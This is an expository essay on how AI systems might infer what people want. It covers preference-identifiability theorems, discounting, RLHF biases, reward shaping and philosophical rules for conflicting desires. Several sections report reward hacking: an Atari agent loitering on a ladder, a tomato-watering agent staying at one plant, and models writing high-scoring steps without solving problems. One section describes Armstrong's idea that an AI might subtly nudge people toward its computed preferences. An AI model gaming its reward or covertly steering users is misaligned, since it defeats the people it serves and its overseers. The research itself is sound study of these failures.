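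Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) state the problem mathematically in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The AI has perfect information about the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer p and R from it.

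Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner produces the behaviour whatever the reward is. Spending evenings playing is therefore compatible with wanting to play, to work or to do something else entirely.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. They then construct three absurd explanations, each of which needs only a short addition to a program that describes the behaviour. For the person with the games, these would be:

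- They want nothing at all, and their planner makes them play anyway.
- They get a point for doing exactly what they do in each situation, and they always choose the action with the highest immediate reward.
- They lose a point for doing exactly what they do in each situation, and they always choose the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any explanation that fits the behaviour must be enough to generate it, so none can be much shorter than these three. Occam's razor therefore can't rule them out.

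Armstrong and Mindermann also show that simplicity alone can't distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. Suppose the sensible explanation is that the person wants to work but gives in to temptation. If we reverse the sign of every reward and use a planner that first reverses the signs back, the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. But under this explanation the person wants to avoid work, so an AI that maximised the reversed function would keep them from working.

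These proofs assume a programming language in which such operations are short. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation had the shortest program, but they would already have to know that explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible explanation has to specify the size of every bias and account for differences such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People's judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, and thousands of years of work on the subject have not produced a simple formula.

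This part of the argument is weaker, because an explanation can be very long and still be the shortest one available. The laws of physics and the starting conditions of the universe are also complicated and hard to find. They too have absurd alternatives, such as an empty starting state and a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. Few physicists would give up on simplicity for these reasons.

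The problem of reversed signs remains even if the conjecture is wrong. If the reversal adds 3 bits to the program, and each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, the reversed explanation still gets an eighth of the original's prior probability. A physicist could put a double negative into the laws of nature and still predict every experiment correctly, but an AI that acts on the reversed reward function would do the opposite of what the person wants.

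Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the AI needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as approximately rational. People must already make some, since the theorem applies to them too and yet they often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. The three absurd explanations would be easy to exclude, but similar ones would take their place, and excluding all of those could amount to writing out the sensible explanation by hand.

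### What hyperbolic discounting leaves hidden

Suppose the AI's designers correctly assume that the person discounts hyperbolically with a known k and plans naively. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) ask what the AI could then learn about the person's rewards from unlimited observation.

In one example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, more than the 0 for going home. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. A naive planner buys the membership and then goes home, much like some of the gym members that DellaVigna and Malmendier studied. A sophisticated planner doesn't buy it. Skalse and Abate add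 a resolute planner, which sticks to the preferences it had at the start and exercises.

Now compare the naive planner with someone who discounts and plans in the same way but wants different things.

| | Wants the benefits of exercise | Likes having a membership |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Benefits afterwards | 30 | 0 |
| Going home | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage of buying over going home, as it seems at the start | 1 | 1 |
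| Advantage of exercising over going home, once a member | −1 | −1 |
| Best plan without discounting | Buy and exercise (total 13) | Buy and go home (total 1) |

The softmax rule depends only on the differences between options, which are the same for both people, so they will buy memberships equally often and skip the gym equally often. Even an AI that knew exactly how both of them discount couldn't tell them apart, however long it watched them, although it ought to encourage one of them to exercise and leave the other alone.

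Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in almost any setting where every episode ends after a limited number of steps. Suppose the AI plans for the person using ordinary exponential discounting. Unless its discount over the first step equals the person's, for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour in the person but calls for a different plan from the AI. With k = 1, the person's weight halves after one step, so the AI's would have to halve too to avoid this result. Watching the person therefore doesn't reveal what they would do without the reversals, which is what an idealised utility function is supposed to show.

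The theorem assumes that the AI watches the person in a single environment, so changing the options can help tell the two kinds of people apart. Suppose the gym also offers a membership that obliges the buyer to exercise. At the start, the naive planner who wants the benefits values it at 1, the same as an ordinary membership, because they expect to exercise anyway. The person who likes having a membership values it at 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, so they will choose it less often. This is a further reason to test people with commitment devices.

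Rawat and Rust cite a proof that, for people who discount exponentially, two sufficiently different environments are enough to determine the rewards up to a constant. More environments don't necessarily solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the reversed explanation fits the person's behaviour in all of them.

*Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making* (Cao, Wu and Xu, 2024) gives a more hopeful result for automated investment advisers. Under certain conditions, an adviser can recover both a client's utility functions and a very general pattern of discounting from how the client divides money between a bond and a stock and how much they spend. However, the client in this model carries out an optimal plan, so they are closer to the resolute planner than to someone who gives in to temptation. Their discounting follows a fixed calendar, which might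 give extra weight to the year when a child starts college, so they don't change their mind when that year arrives.

### Recent methods

Companies that train chatbots on people's preferences mostly use simpler assumptions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward function to people's choices between answers, then train the chatbot to score well on it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) points out that this method assumes people choose rationally and in line with their long-term objectives.

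*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes adjusting α, the softmax rule's reliability number, according to the answers being compared, so that a choice likely to reflect a bias can count for less. This is easier than modelling how each bias works, but lowering α only makes the AI less confident that someone who keeps choosing donuts prefers them. To infer that they prefer the café, the AI needs a model of the direction in which people err. The paper cites 2023 work by Chan and colleagues, which found that modelling people's systematic errors can lead to better inferences than assuming they choose perfectly.

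In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person who chooses badly at first and gradually learns to choose well. They prove guarantees for some ways of inferring such a person's preferences and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. Their model fits a beginner at chess better than the person with the games, who doesn't improve.

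Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study biases that don't fade. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates, and an AI sees the choices but not the results. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, but the user mistakes 40% of its failures for successes. The option then seems to succeed 70% of the time, so the user behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option really succeeds 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method based on the choices alone can tell these two users apart better than guessing.

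One way to detect confirmation bias is to intervene. A user with this bias tends to overlook failures of an option they already believe in. If the AI makes that option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user will give up on it, while a user with a strong confirmation bias will probably keep choosing it. The test isn't reliable for users who misread a fixed share of results whatever they believe. It is still an open question whether an AI could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

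Temptation is a different problem from false beliefs, because someone can know exactly how a donut will make them feel and still buy it. An intervention can also help infer this person's preferences, but it needs to change when they choose, not how well the options turn out. Making someone's games crash for a week would only test what they believe about the games.

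## Telling what a person wants for itself from what they want as a means

Suppose an AI has allowed for temptation and concluded, correctly, that the person with the games would rather work than play. It still has to work out whether they like working or only want what work brings. Alice's assistant faces the same question when she picks vegetables over ice cream for her health. If it wrongly records that she likes vegetables, the mistake does no harm while vegetables are good for her, because serving them is right either way. But if a doctor tells Alice that vegetables are making her ill, the assistant may look for a way round the advice to satisfy her supposed love of them.

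Marklund and colleagues show that an AI using a common method of learning rewards can systematically mistake what a person wants as a means for something they want for itself. They also show that in some environments even a slight mistake of this kind leads to the worst behaviour available.

### Why comparisons record value

Developers often learn a reward function by showing people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asking which they prefer. The usual model assumes that people add up the reward within each clip and mostly choose the clip with the larger sum, following the softmax rule. It leaves out whatever happens after the clip ends. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a chess player who cares only about winning. The player will often prefer the clip in which their side captures the queen, because they expect the capture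 to lead to a win. Similarly, someone may choose a car partly by how well they expect it to age.

To see what the learner makes of such choices, write r for the person's true reward and V for value. Each clip shows a single step from the same state s, and one clip ends in state a while the other ends in state b. The person compares r(s) + V(a) with r(s) + V(b). The learner, which is looking for a reward function r̂, assumes they are comparing r̂(s) + r̂(a) with r̂(s) + r̂(b). The starting state cancels on both sides, so with enough data the learner fits the choices exactly by setting

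r̂(a) − r̂(b) = V(a) − V(b).

If the comparisons connect all the states, directly or through other states, then the learned reward r̂ equals the value function V plus a constant. Longer clips contain more of the actual reward, so with them r̂ is a mixture of reward and value.

The person with the games might well prefer a clip of themselves sitting down at the desk to one where they switch on the console, because they are thinking of the exam. The learner would then give sitting at the desk a high reward.

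### How a small bonus can ruin the result

Marklund and colleagues use a three-state environment to test whether this is harmless. It could even be useful, since it rewards the AI for being where the person wants it to be. In the common state the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave succeeds with probability ε at each step. It then reaches the instrumental state, where the reward is −1 and it can stay or move on. Moving on takes it to the terminal state, which has a large reward M, and from there it returns to the common state. The three states could be, for example, ordinary life, revising for an exam and passing it.

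With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, the agent waits 100 steps on average before it leaves the common state. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 a step, which is the highest average it can earn. The lowest is −1 a step, which it gets if it enters the instrumental state and stays there.

Suppose the proxy is right about everything except the instrumental state, which it scores at 0.25 instead of −1. It still scores the terminal state 80 times higher. But an agent that stays in the instrumental state collects 0.25 a step, while one that completes the round collects 20.25 over 102 steps, or 0.199 a step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there for ever. By the person's own utility function, it earns −1 a step, which is worse than never leaving the common state.

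Marklund and colleagues define the confusion more generally as a blend, (1 − β)r + βV, in which β is the share of value. Their formulas give the points at which the agent gets stuck when M is 20:

| ε | Average wait in the common state | Most the agent can truly earn per step | It stays if the proxy scores the instrumental state above | It stays if the share of value is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
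| 0.01 | 100 steps | 0.19 | 0.20 | 6% |
| 1/15 | 15 steps | 1.12 | 1.25 | 13% |
| 1 | 1 step | 6.33 | 10 | It never stays |

In the last row the agent can get back to the goal every three steps, and even a proxy made entirely of value keeps it moving. The harm therefore occurs only if states with high reward are hard to revisit and the agent can occupy states with high value but poor reward without limit. Many human projects seem to meet both conditions, such as a degree, where a student graduates once but can revise indefinitely.

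If M is large enough and ε small enough, any fixed share of value leads to the same outcome. When the learner mistakes value entirely for reward, as it does with one-step clips, M doesn't need to be very large. At ε = 0.01, the agent gets stuck whenever the terminal reward exceeds about 1.01, which includes almost every goal whose reward outweighs the penalty of 1 for pursuing it.

These results come from one toy environment, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem to later work. Their definition requires the same blend in every state, which they expect to be too strict for real reward functions. They also judge the agent by its average reward over an endless future, where a small steady bonus can outweigh a large rare one. An agent that discounted exponentially with a factor of 0.95 would value staying put at 0.25/(1 − 0.95) = 5, and would leave at once for the 20 points one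 step away. But an AI meant to serve someone's long-term desires would have to be much more patient than that, and with enough patience it would get stuck too.

### Ladders, tomatoes and therapists

The best-known real example comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), in which agents learned to play video games from people's comparisons and demonstrations. One game, Montezuma's Revenge, requires the player to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Completing the level would have ended the game and all further reward.

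Such failures persisted only when the researchers had stopped collecting feedback. When people kept comparing clips during training, they could mark the agent down for loitering. This is encouraging for Atari games, where anyone can see that the agent is stuck, but it would take much longer to notice that an assistant was keeping someone busy with revision.

A learner can also mistake a means for an end when the preferences it learns from don't take future reward into account. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) trained an agent to water tomatoes on a small grid. The true reward counted only the first visit to each tomato, and a program generated preferences between pairs of runs from that reward, without considering future reward. In many of the 1,800 comparisons, the preferred run had more tomato visits.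 Because visits and watering occurred together in the data, the learner rewarded every visit, and the agent stayed at one tomato.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoided the problem by starting from a rough handwritten reward function and using preferences only to correct it. This works if the designer can write an informative starting function. When they started from a random reward function, the method failed to reach near-optimal performance.

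Language models have shown a related pattern. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems while a second model scored each step of the answer. When they added up the scores, the models learned to write high-scoring steps that set out how to approach a problem, without going on to solve it. Scoring each answer by its worst step largely removed the incentive to add such steps, but the researchers also had to deal with models that cut their answers to a single step or none.

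Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. An AI trained on comparisons of therapy transcripts might learn to count each short abstention as a reward. A cured patient leaves and provides no more reward, so the AI could collect the most reward by arranging one-minute abstentions for years. The company would presumably notice and fix this fault, but the AI might then pursue some other intermediate step.

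### Paying for progress without changing the goal

Designers have long wanted to reward progress, because an agent that gets no reward until it reaches a distant goal learns slowly. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle closer to a destination. It learned to ride in circles around the destination, collecting the reward each time it moved closer.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives each state s a potential, Φ(s), which can be any number. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

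F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Such a bonus never changes which behaviour is best. If a bonus doesn't have this form, there are environments in which it makes worse behaviour look best, so the designer would need to know more about the environment to rely on it.

The three-state example shows why this works. Let γ be 1 and let the potentials be roughly the states' values: 0 for the common state, 18.6 for the instrumental state and 19.8 for the terminal state. The agent gains 18.6 on entering the instrumental state and another 1.2 on reaching the terminal state, then loses 19.8 on returning to the common state, so the bonuses cancel over a full round. Staying in the instrumental state doesn't change the potential, so the agent earns no bonus there and still loses 1 a step. Similarly, the cyclist would lose, when riding away from the goal, whatever it had gained by riding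 towards it.

Shaping solves the problem for a designer who already knows which rewards are hints and which are the goal. An AI that infers rewards from people's choices gets the two mixed together. It might still learn something like a shaped reward by luck, depending on how people judge the clips. For example, one clip might show a student who is nearly ready for an exam spending the evening idle, and another might show a student who has never opened the book starting to read. Someone who judges by where each student ends up will prefer the first clip, while someone who judges by how well each student decided will prefer the second.

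Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) studied the second kind of judge in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. The standard method learns the advantage of each action from that judge's choices. An action's advantage is how far it falls short of the best action in the same state, so the best action always scores 0. In the three-state example, moving on from the instrumental state scores 0 and staying scores about −1.19, so an agent that treats these scores as rewards will move on. Knox and colleagues show that using advantages as rewards amounts to reward shaping with the value function as the potential, which may explain why the standard method has worked so well despite its doubtful model of people.

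Treating the scores as rewards can fail when the scores are estimates. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't show whether all the scores are slightly too high or too low. If they are too high, some loop may have a positive total, and the agent will go round it for ever. If they are too low, the agent will end the task as soon as it can, even when it should continue. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests on small grids, comparing agents that treated the scores as rewards with agents that picked the highest-scoring action. Their performance differed in 75 tests, and in 73 of these the total for the best loop correctly predicted which agent would do better.

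Knox and colleagues also report that a model based on the quality of decisions fits real human preferences better than one based on summed reward. People probably judge by both, so a developer who relied on them to judge only the quality of decisions would take a considerable risk.

### Learning goals and expectations separately

Marklund and Van Roy propose changing the learner's model of the person. It should score a clip by the rewards inside it plus the value of the state in which it ends:

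score = r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + V(final state).

The learner then estimates r and V together from the same choices. The AI maximises only r, and V accounts for what the person expects to happen afterwards.

This should work even if those expectations are wrong. Suppose a person wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid, and wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right. They will prefer clips in which it heads left. A learner that assumes the person judges decisions correctly will infer that there is something good on the left. Marklund and Van Roy's model includes the mistake in V and keeps the reward at the treasure.

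They prove that if r and V fit all of a person's preferences between clips, then r expresses the person's goals. The proof assumes that a reward function can express the person's preferences over endless futures, and that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. They then simulated two people who had the same goal on a grid of 25 squares, but one believed that the edges wrapped round. The learner recovered the shared reward function from either person's choices, but it needed about 15,000 of them to bring the typical error down to a tenth of the range of rewards. It learned even more slowly when differences in value were larger compared with the rewards.

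Comparing clips that end in the same state makes this much faster, because V cancels out. The assistant could ask Alice whether she would choose vegetables or ice cream if both would leave her equally healthy. If she switches to ice cream, she wanted the vegetables as a means. The person with the games could compare an evening of work with an evening of play that leaves them with the same marks, salary and reputation. If they still choose work, they probably want it partly for itself.

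That question is harder than it looks because someone who wants to be a person who works cares about how they got their marks. For them, an evening that leaves the memory of having worked ends in a different state from one that doesn't. Marklund and Van Roy acknowledge that their model assumes rewards depend on states the AI can observe. Their theorem also gives no special weight to the present, so a developer would have to add a model of temptation before using it on someone who gives in to games.

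### Inferring one want from another

The remedies so far separate rewards from values but don't record which means serve which ends. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that these links are also worth learning. A utility function can record how much Miriam likes being vaccinated and how much she likes not having the flu, but not that she wants the first because of the second. An AI that sees her get a flu shot and assigns reward to being vaccinated itself has misunderstood her, and it can't infer that she would also want to avoid the flu by other means.

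De Font-Reaulx proposes a model of what the person believes causes what, in which the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of its impacts on other outcomes.

Here r(o) is what o is worth in itself. The impact of o on another outcome is the expected value of that outcome if o happens, minus its expected value if o doesn't. Suppose Miriam rates having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and thinks a shot would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. The shot's impact is −4 − (−10) = 6. If she dislikes needles enough to rate the shot itself at −1, its total value to her is 5 and she gets it. If she learns that she is already immune, the impact falls to 0 and the total to −1. An AI that had recorded the 5 as what the shot is worth in itself would keep booking appointments after she no longer wanted one.

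An AI can reason from a means to the end it serves, and from that end to other means. It can infer from Miriam's flu shot that she wants to avoid the flu, and then predict that she would want to stay away from a coughing colleague. De Font-Reaulx thinks people reason this way all the time, which is how they can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom.

The proposal includes no experiment, and a single choice doesn't show how to divide a value between r and the impacts. Miriam would also get the shot if she enjoyed injections and expected no benefit from it. To tell these motives apart, the AI would need to see what she does when her beliefs change, for instance after a test shows that she is immune. It would also need a fairly good picture of her beliefs, including the false ones.

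False beliefs raise a further difficulty, which de Font-Reaulx leaves open. Suppose someone smokes because they think it barely affects their health, and would stop if they knew better. An AI with a model of means and ends could infer that this person wants both cigarettes and good health, and that they pursue both only because they are mistaken about smoking. But the model wouldn't settle whether the AI should buy the cigarettes.

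## Deciding which desires count when they conflict

Suppose an AI knows how the person with the games discounts delay, what they believe about work, and which of their desires are means to something else. At eight in the evening, the person wants to play but also wants to be someone who works. The AI's knowledge doesn't determine which of these desires it should serve.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with an older experiment on coffee mugs. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who received the mug first and could then sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12. Both groups could go home with the same things, so the gap looks irrational. But the data don't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, and testing more students would only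 measure the gap more precisely.

Asking the person with the games doesn't settle the matter either. Their answer is more evidence, but it may depend on the hour and their mood, so the AI needs a reason to trust it over what they did last night. Whoever builds the AI has to choose a rule for deciding which desires count, and that choice is a judgement about what matters in a person's life. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have suggested at least five such rules, and each would lead the AI to act differently.

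### Siding with the long-run self

The economists O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a choice between seven hours of an unpleasant task on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. In February, almost everyone would prefer the seven hours, but when April 1 arrives, most people put the task off. The simplified discounting that Read and van Leeuwen applied to snacks explains the switch. If the future counts for less than seven-eighths as much as the present, eight hours of the task later seem less unpleasant than seven hours now.

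O'Donoghue and Rabin's long-run criterion removes this extra discount and keeps the rest of the person's preferences. They judge a choice from an imagined earlier date, when the person has nothing to decide and gives all later days equal weight. By this criterion, putting the task off is a mistake that loses the person an hour. An AI using it would also treat most of the evenings of play as mistakes and help the person get to the desk.

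An assistant could limit play without forbidding it. In *Optimal taxes for sin goods*, O'Donoghue and Rabin consider taxing products that people over-consume and returning the money to consumers, as well as licences that make people decide in advance how much they will consume. The assistant could copy the licences by asking the person every Sunday how many evenings of play they want that week, and switching the console off once those are used up.

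Just warning people about their weak self-control would be less reliable. According to *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002), people who know they will have self-control problems may consume less or more of an addictive product, depending on their environment. Someone who expects to give in tomorrow anyway may see little point in holding out tonight.

Other economists accept the same model of discounting but choose a different criterion. Some give the present self authority over all later selves. Tonight's self wants to play now and work from tomorrow, so the AI would leave the console on tonight and lock it for tomorrow. If the AI then consulted tomorrow's self, it would unlock the console again. A stricter criterion would allow a restriction only if every successive self gained from it. That would rule out almost every restriction, because people near the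 end of life have little use for commitment, even if they badly wanted it forty years earlier. The long-run criterion avoids both results, but it lets the preferences people have when planning an evening override the ones they have during it.

### Counting only the choices that never change

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) try not to favour any one self. They separate the options from "ancillary conditions", such as where a dish stands on a cafeteria counter, which can affect a choice but which the planner considers irrelevant to the person's good. Under their basic rule, one option ranks above another only if the person prefers it whatever the ancillary conditions are.

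Suppose the AI's designers treat the time of choosing as an ancillary condition. The person picks work over play a week ahead, but play over work on the evening itself. At any time, they pick either one over cleaning the oven, so the AI can conclude that it shouldn't make them clean the oven. It has no ranking between play and work, and Bernheim and Rangel accept that a planner may have "to live with whatever ambiguity remains".

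The rule could leave many conflicts unresolved. It gives no ranking for the roughly 75 of the 200 Amsterdam employees who switched between fruit and an unhealthy snack. Of the other 125 employees, 96 chose something unhealthy both times, so an AI that acted only on these settled preferences would mostly hand out crisps and chocolate.

To reduce the number of unranked pairs, Bernheim and Rangel suggest leaving out choices made when someone's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out a plan was impaired. If tiredness after dinner stops the person from carrying out their plans, the evening choices are excluded and work ranks above play. If they can't properly imagine a free evening a week ahead, the advance choices are excluded instead, and play ranks above work. Psychologists could measure both impairments, but the designers would still have to decide how severe each must be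 to disqualify a choice.

### Wishes about wishes

People also have desires about their desires, an idea central to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of what a person is. This idea suggests a different rule, that the AI should follow the desires the person endorses acting on. The person with the games wants to play but would rather be moved by the desire to work, so the AI helps them work.

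The long-run criterion gives the same result here, but it gives a different one for a neighbour who plays just as much, breaks just as many plans and is happy to be someone who gets carried away by games. An AI that followed endorsed desires would leave the neighbour alone, and probably also many of the 42% of participants in the phone experiment who expressed no wish to change their use, even if a model attributed some of that use to lapses.

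However, a person's circumstances can also shape what they endorse. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point to feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes what people want from work, care and obedience. Someone brought up to put others first may sincerely endorse giving up every evening to them. The AI could ask whether they endorse that endorsement, but it could then ask the same about their answer, and so on indefinitely. Endorsements can also be weak, and a vague wish to be someone who reads poetry shouldn't override every desire to read a thriller.

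Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, has a plan that takes account of wishes about wishes without always letting them win. It starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons people make in their heads between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor. The plan has roughly six steps:

1. Identify the partial preferences and their strengths, using short hypothetical questions that don't put the person in an unusual state of mind.
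2. Sort them into preferences about the world, preferences about one's own identity, preferences about preferences (meta-preferences) and preferences about how to combine everything.
3. Group similar preferences and extend each group to situations the person wasn't thinking of.
4. Combine the meta-preferences and use the result to raise or lower the weights of the preferences they refer to.
5. Add up the reweighted preferences, with less weight for those about extreme situations.
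6. Check the result for disasters, using standards that are hard to express as ordinary preferences.

The wish to be someone who works is a preference about identity, and it also acts as a meta-preference that lowers the weight of wanting to play. The AI favours work if this wish is strong, but a strong love of games can still outweigh a vague one. The plan also corrects for false beliefs. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they wrongly expect it to make them happy and respected, the AI pursues happiness and respect for them and steers them away from that person.

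Armstrong acknowledges that treating these mental comparisons as a person's preferences is a choice that doesn't follow from the facts alone. When to measure them is another choice. The plan builds a utility function for one moment, or a short period around it, so the person with the games might get one function at eight in the evening and another the next morning.

He thought this route had at least a 10% chance of leading to a safe AI. He also suggested that an AI with a fairly safe result might have to nudge people towards it subtly, because people who are told what their true preferences are will probably insist that they are slightly different. A commenter replied that people who discovered this would trust the AI less, and asked why the AI shouldn't just let them change the result.

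### Counting how long a desire lasts

In *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, Bostrom assumes for the sake of argument that it is good to satisfy desires, and asks whether a desire should count for more if someone has held it longer. He imagines two people who live for two hours. One wants a certain wall to be yellow the whole time. The other wants it to be blue for the first hour and green for the second. Someone has to paint the wall after they die.

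If every desire counted equally, the three colours would be equally good choices. Bostrom argues that this would favour the person who changed their mind, because satisfying them for half their life would count as much as satisfying the other person for a whole life. He therefore counts desires minute by minute, which gives yellow 120 minutes and blue and green 60 each. A desire's weight is then proportional to its duration, provided that the desires are equally strong, well informed and so on.

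Only experienced time counts, since otherwise someone who wanted to be king could build up a claim to the throne by sleeping for thousands of years. Bostrom also comes to doubt that a desire counts while the person isn't thinking about it, and this changes the result for the person with the games. Suppose they decided two weeks ago to work tonight and have spent an hour thinking about it since, but have been consciously wanting to play for the last three hours. If only conscious desires count, play wins by 3 to 1. If the desire to work counts for all 16 waking hours of each day, it has built up 224 hours, and work wins by about 75 to 1.

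The rule can also make it hard to change one's mind. Bostrom's example is Simbad, a sailor who wanted a burial at sea all his life but in his last week asks to be buried next to his wife in the churchyard. There may be good reasons to follow the later wish, such as that it is better informed, or that Simbad always wanted a fitting end and only now realised what that was. But if no such reason applies, Bostrom accepts that someone who cares only about satisfying desires should bury him at sea. By the same reasoning, if a woman has wanted to be a doctor since she was six and decides at thirty to become a painter, she would have to want to be a painter for 24 years before that desire counted as much.

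One alternative is to count only the latest desire. Bostrom objects that, under special relativity, the order of two distant events can depend on how fast the observer is moving, so someone with a fast enough spaceship could escape a moral obligation. He grants that the argument doesn't straightforwardly apply to people making decisions about their own lives. An AI acting on someone's behalf would presumably be travelling with them, so the objection matters little in practice here.

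### Regret at too much restraint

Kivetz and Keinan (2006), in *Repenting Hyperopia*, found that people tend to regret choosing pleasure over work shortly afterwards, but tend to regret choosing work over pleasure years later. This differs from the usual assumption in research on self-control, that people regret giving in. They attribute the change to guilt about indulgence fading while the feeling of having missed out grows. Harvard Magazine's *The Poor Payoff of Pleasure Postponed* (2009) gives the example of college students who thought they had relaxed too much during their latest winter break, but had studied and worked too much during the one before.

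In an earlier draft, Keinan and Kivetz describe testing this on other people's regrets. They asked 44 travellers at a train station to judge who regretted their choice more, someone who had chosen to work or someone who had gone to a celebration instead. They varied whether this had happened yesterday or twenty years ago. In other studies, they found that thinking about short-term regret made people choose work and necessities, while thinking about long-term regret made them choose leisure and luxuries. An AI that asked people what they would regret could therefore push them towards either kind of choice by deciding how far ahead to ask them to look.

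Keinan and Kivetz's claim that people can later wish they had indulged more is about everyday choices, and they don't extend it to longtime smokers or compulsive shoppers. Even for everyday choices, regret felt long afterwards may be no better a guide than immediate guilt, because someone who wishes they had spent less time in the library already has the degree it helped them earn. But a rule should also be able to handle too much restraint. Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2019) cite the economist Loewenstein's argument that being too farsighted can be a self-control problem too.

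As a test, take a student who works through every holiday, approves of this at the time and regrets it for decades.

| What counts | The person who plays but wants to work | The student who works and later regrets it |
|---|---|---|
| The long-run self | Help them work | Leave them working, unless the model includes missed fun as a later cost |
| Choices that never change | No ranking | Help them work, because they always chose it |
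| Endorsed desires | Help them work | Help them work, because they don't yet regret it |
| Partial preferences, adjusted by meta-preferences | Work, if the wish to be a worker is strong | Work, if the AI measures their preferences now |
| Duration | Depends on whether desires count when the person isn't thinking about them | Probably play, if the AI can foresee the regret |

Under most of the rules, the student stays at the desk. The long-run criterion suits this problem especially badly, because removing a bias towards the present can only shift someone's choices towards later rewards.

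### The missing rational agent

Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. They argue that it implausibly assumes a perfectly rational agent is trapped inside each person's faulty psychological shell. If no such agent exists, there may be no consistent preferences to recover.

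Infante and colleagues give the example of Joe, who takes whichever of cream cake or fruit is displayed more prominently in a cafeteria. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but that knowledge doesn't determine how he should weigh health against enjoyment. Infante and colleagues know of no argument that there must be a correct way to do so. If he can't rank the two, he can take the more prominent one without making an error in reasoning, so his choices may depend on the display as Joe's do. He could invent a ranking to make his choices consistent, but that wouldn't reveal a preference Joe already had.

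Similarly, perfect self-control would let the person with the games carry out any decision about their evenings, but it wouldn't help them choose one.

The statistician Leonard Savage faced a milder version of this problem. When he first saw Allais's gambles, he made the same choices as many other people, which violated the independence condition in his own theory of rational choice. He then redescribed the gambles as draws from a hundred numbered tickets, reversed one of his choices and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think this was the only correct way to resolve the conflict.

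They accept some attempts to identify mistakes. If a household could buy the same energy for less from another supplier, it seems safe to assume that it would rather pay less. This is because prices rank the two options independently of anyone's feelings, but nothing similar ranks cake and fruit, or play and work.

Hausman (2016) replies in *On the Econ within* that purification does not need an inner agent. He describes a woman who cares about her health but sometimes goes on sugar binges and immediately regrets them. Her other attitudes seem enough to show that she would choose fruit over cake if she were rational. Purified preferences could also be defined as those a person would have if all their attitudes were consistent, whatever psychological process produced them.

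These replies show that economists needn't believe in a hidden reasoner. But the person with the games could become consistent by giving up either the games or the wish to work, so requiring consistency doesn't settle which desire should count. Hausman's example is persuasive because nearly everything except the craving counts against the binges. It also relies on immediate regret, and Kivetz and Keinan found that regret over everyday indulgences can fade.

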